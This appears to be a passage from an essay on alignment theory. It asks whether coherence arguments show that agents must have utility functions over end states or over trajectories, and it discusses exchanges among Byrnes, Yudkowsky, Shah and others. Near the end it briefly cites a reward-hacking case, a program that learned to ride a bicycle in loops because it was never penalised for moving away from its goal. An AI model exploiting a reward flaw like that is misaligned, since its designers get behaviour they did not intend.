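Asking whether an author would be just as happy with forged records of a thousand years of readers is a useful test of whether she values the records or the readers. If she would object to the forgery, she cares about the readers.

Wentworth and Lorell describe coherence in terms of the preferences an agent reveals through its choices, while Grace looks for preferences inside the agent, so they are answering different questions. An agent's complete policy can be enough to prove that it isn't optimising any nontrivial value of the final state. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the agent was trying to optimise such a value, and we can't learn that from the policy.

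### Was utility ever meant to be about end states?

In 2025 one of Byrnes's readers claimed that Yudkowsky had always thought of utility as a function of the world's whole trajectory, and that Byrnes was wrong to say Yudkowsky's theory was about future states. Byrnes had already withdrawn that statement. He guessed that Yudkowsky would give the right answer if asked directly, but suspected that Yudkowsky hadn't worked its consequences into the rest of his thinking.

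If the reader is right, the taxi example has to rest on what the traveller says she prefers, because her rides alone would fit some utility function over trajectories. Byrnes and the reader agreed about much of the theory. Byrnes said that any preference can go into a utility function, which then implies nothing about behaviour until we restrict it. The reader wanted anyone who proposes a preference about trajectories to write the function down, because otherwise they may imagine a different trade-off in each case without noticing. It is fair to ask the same of the traveller. To work out whether she should pay $50 for a third ride, we need to know how much she values each ride, not just that she likes moving.

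In a more recent comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky says it misses how the argument works in practice. If an AI learns in an environment that scores it on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will score worse. The same is true of living things, which is why in daily life they mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. On this view, it doesn't matter that some possible agent might love going in circles, because training and natural selection would rarely produce one.

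Others replied that this adds a premise about how people train AI systems, and that the argument depends mostly on it. One participant imagined a class of teenagers playing with a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they finish with, but they love making prices match their favourite funny numbers, so the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another participant answered that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to those who make consistent choices.

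Both answers may be right, depending on whether losing money stops the agent from repeating the cycle. A tourist with a good salary can afford to travel in a circle every summer. How an agent is rewarded also matters. One program learned to ride a bicycle in loops because its designers rewarded it for moving toward a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away.

We can learn something about an agent's preferences from how it came to exist. If a courier company has spent years selecting routing software for cheap deliveries, and the software sends a van all the way round the city and back to the depot with the same parcels, the route is probably a mistake, but it probably wouldn't be one for a sightseeing company's bus.
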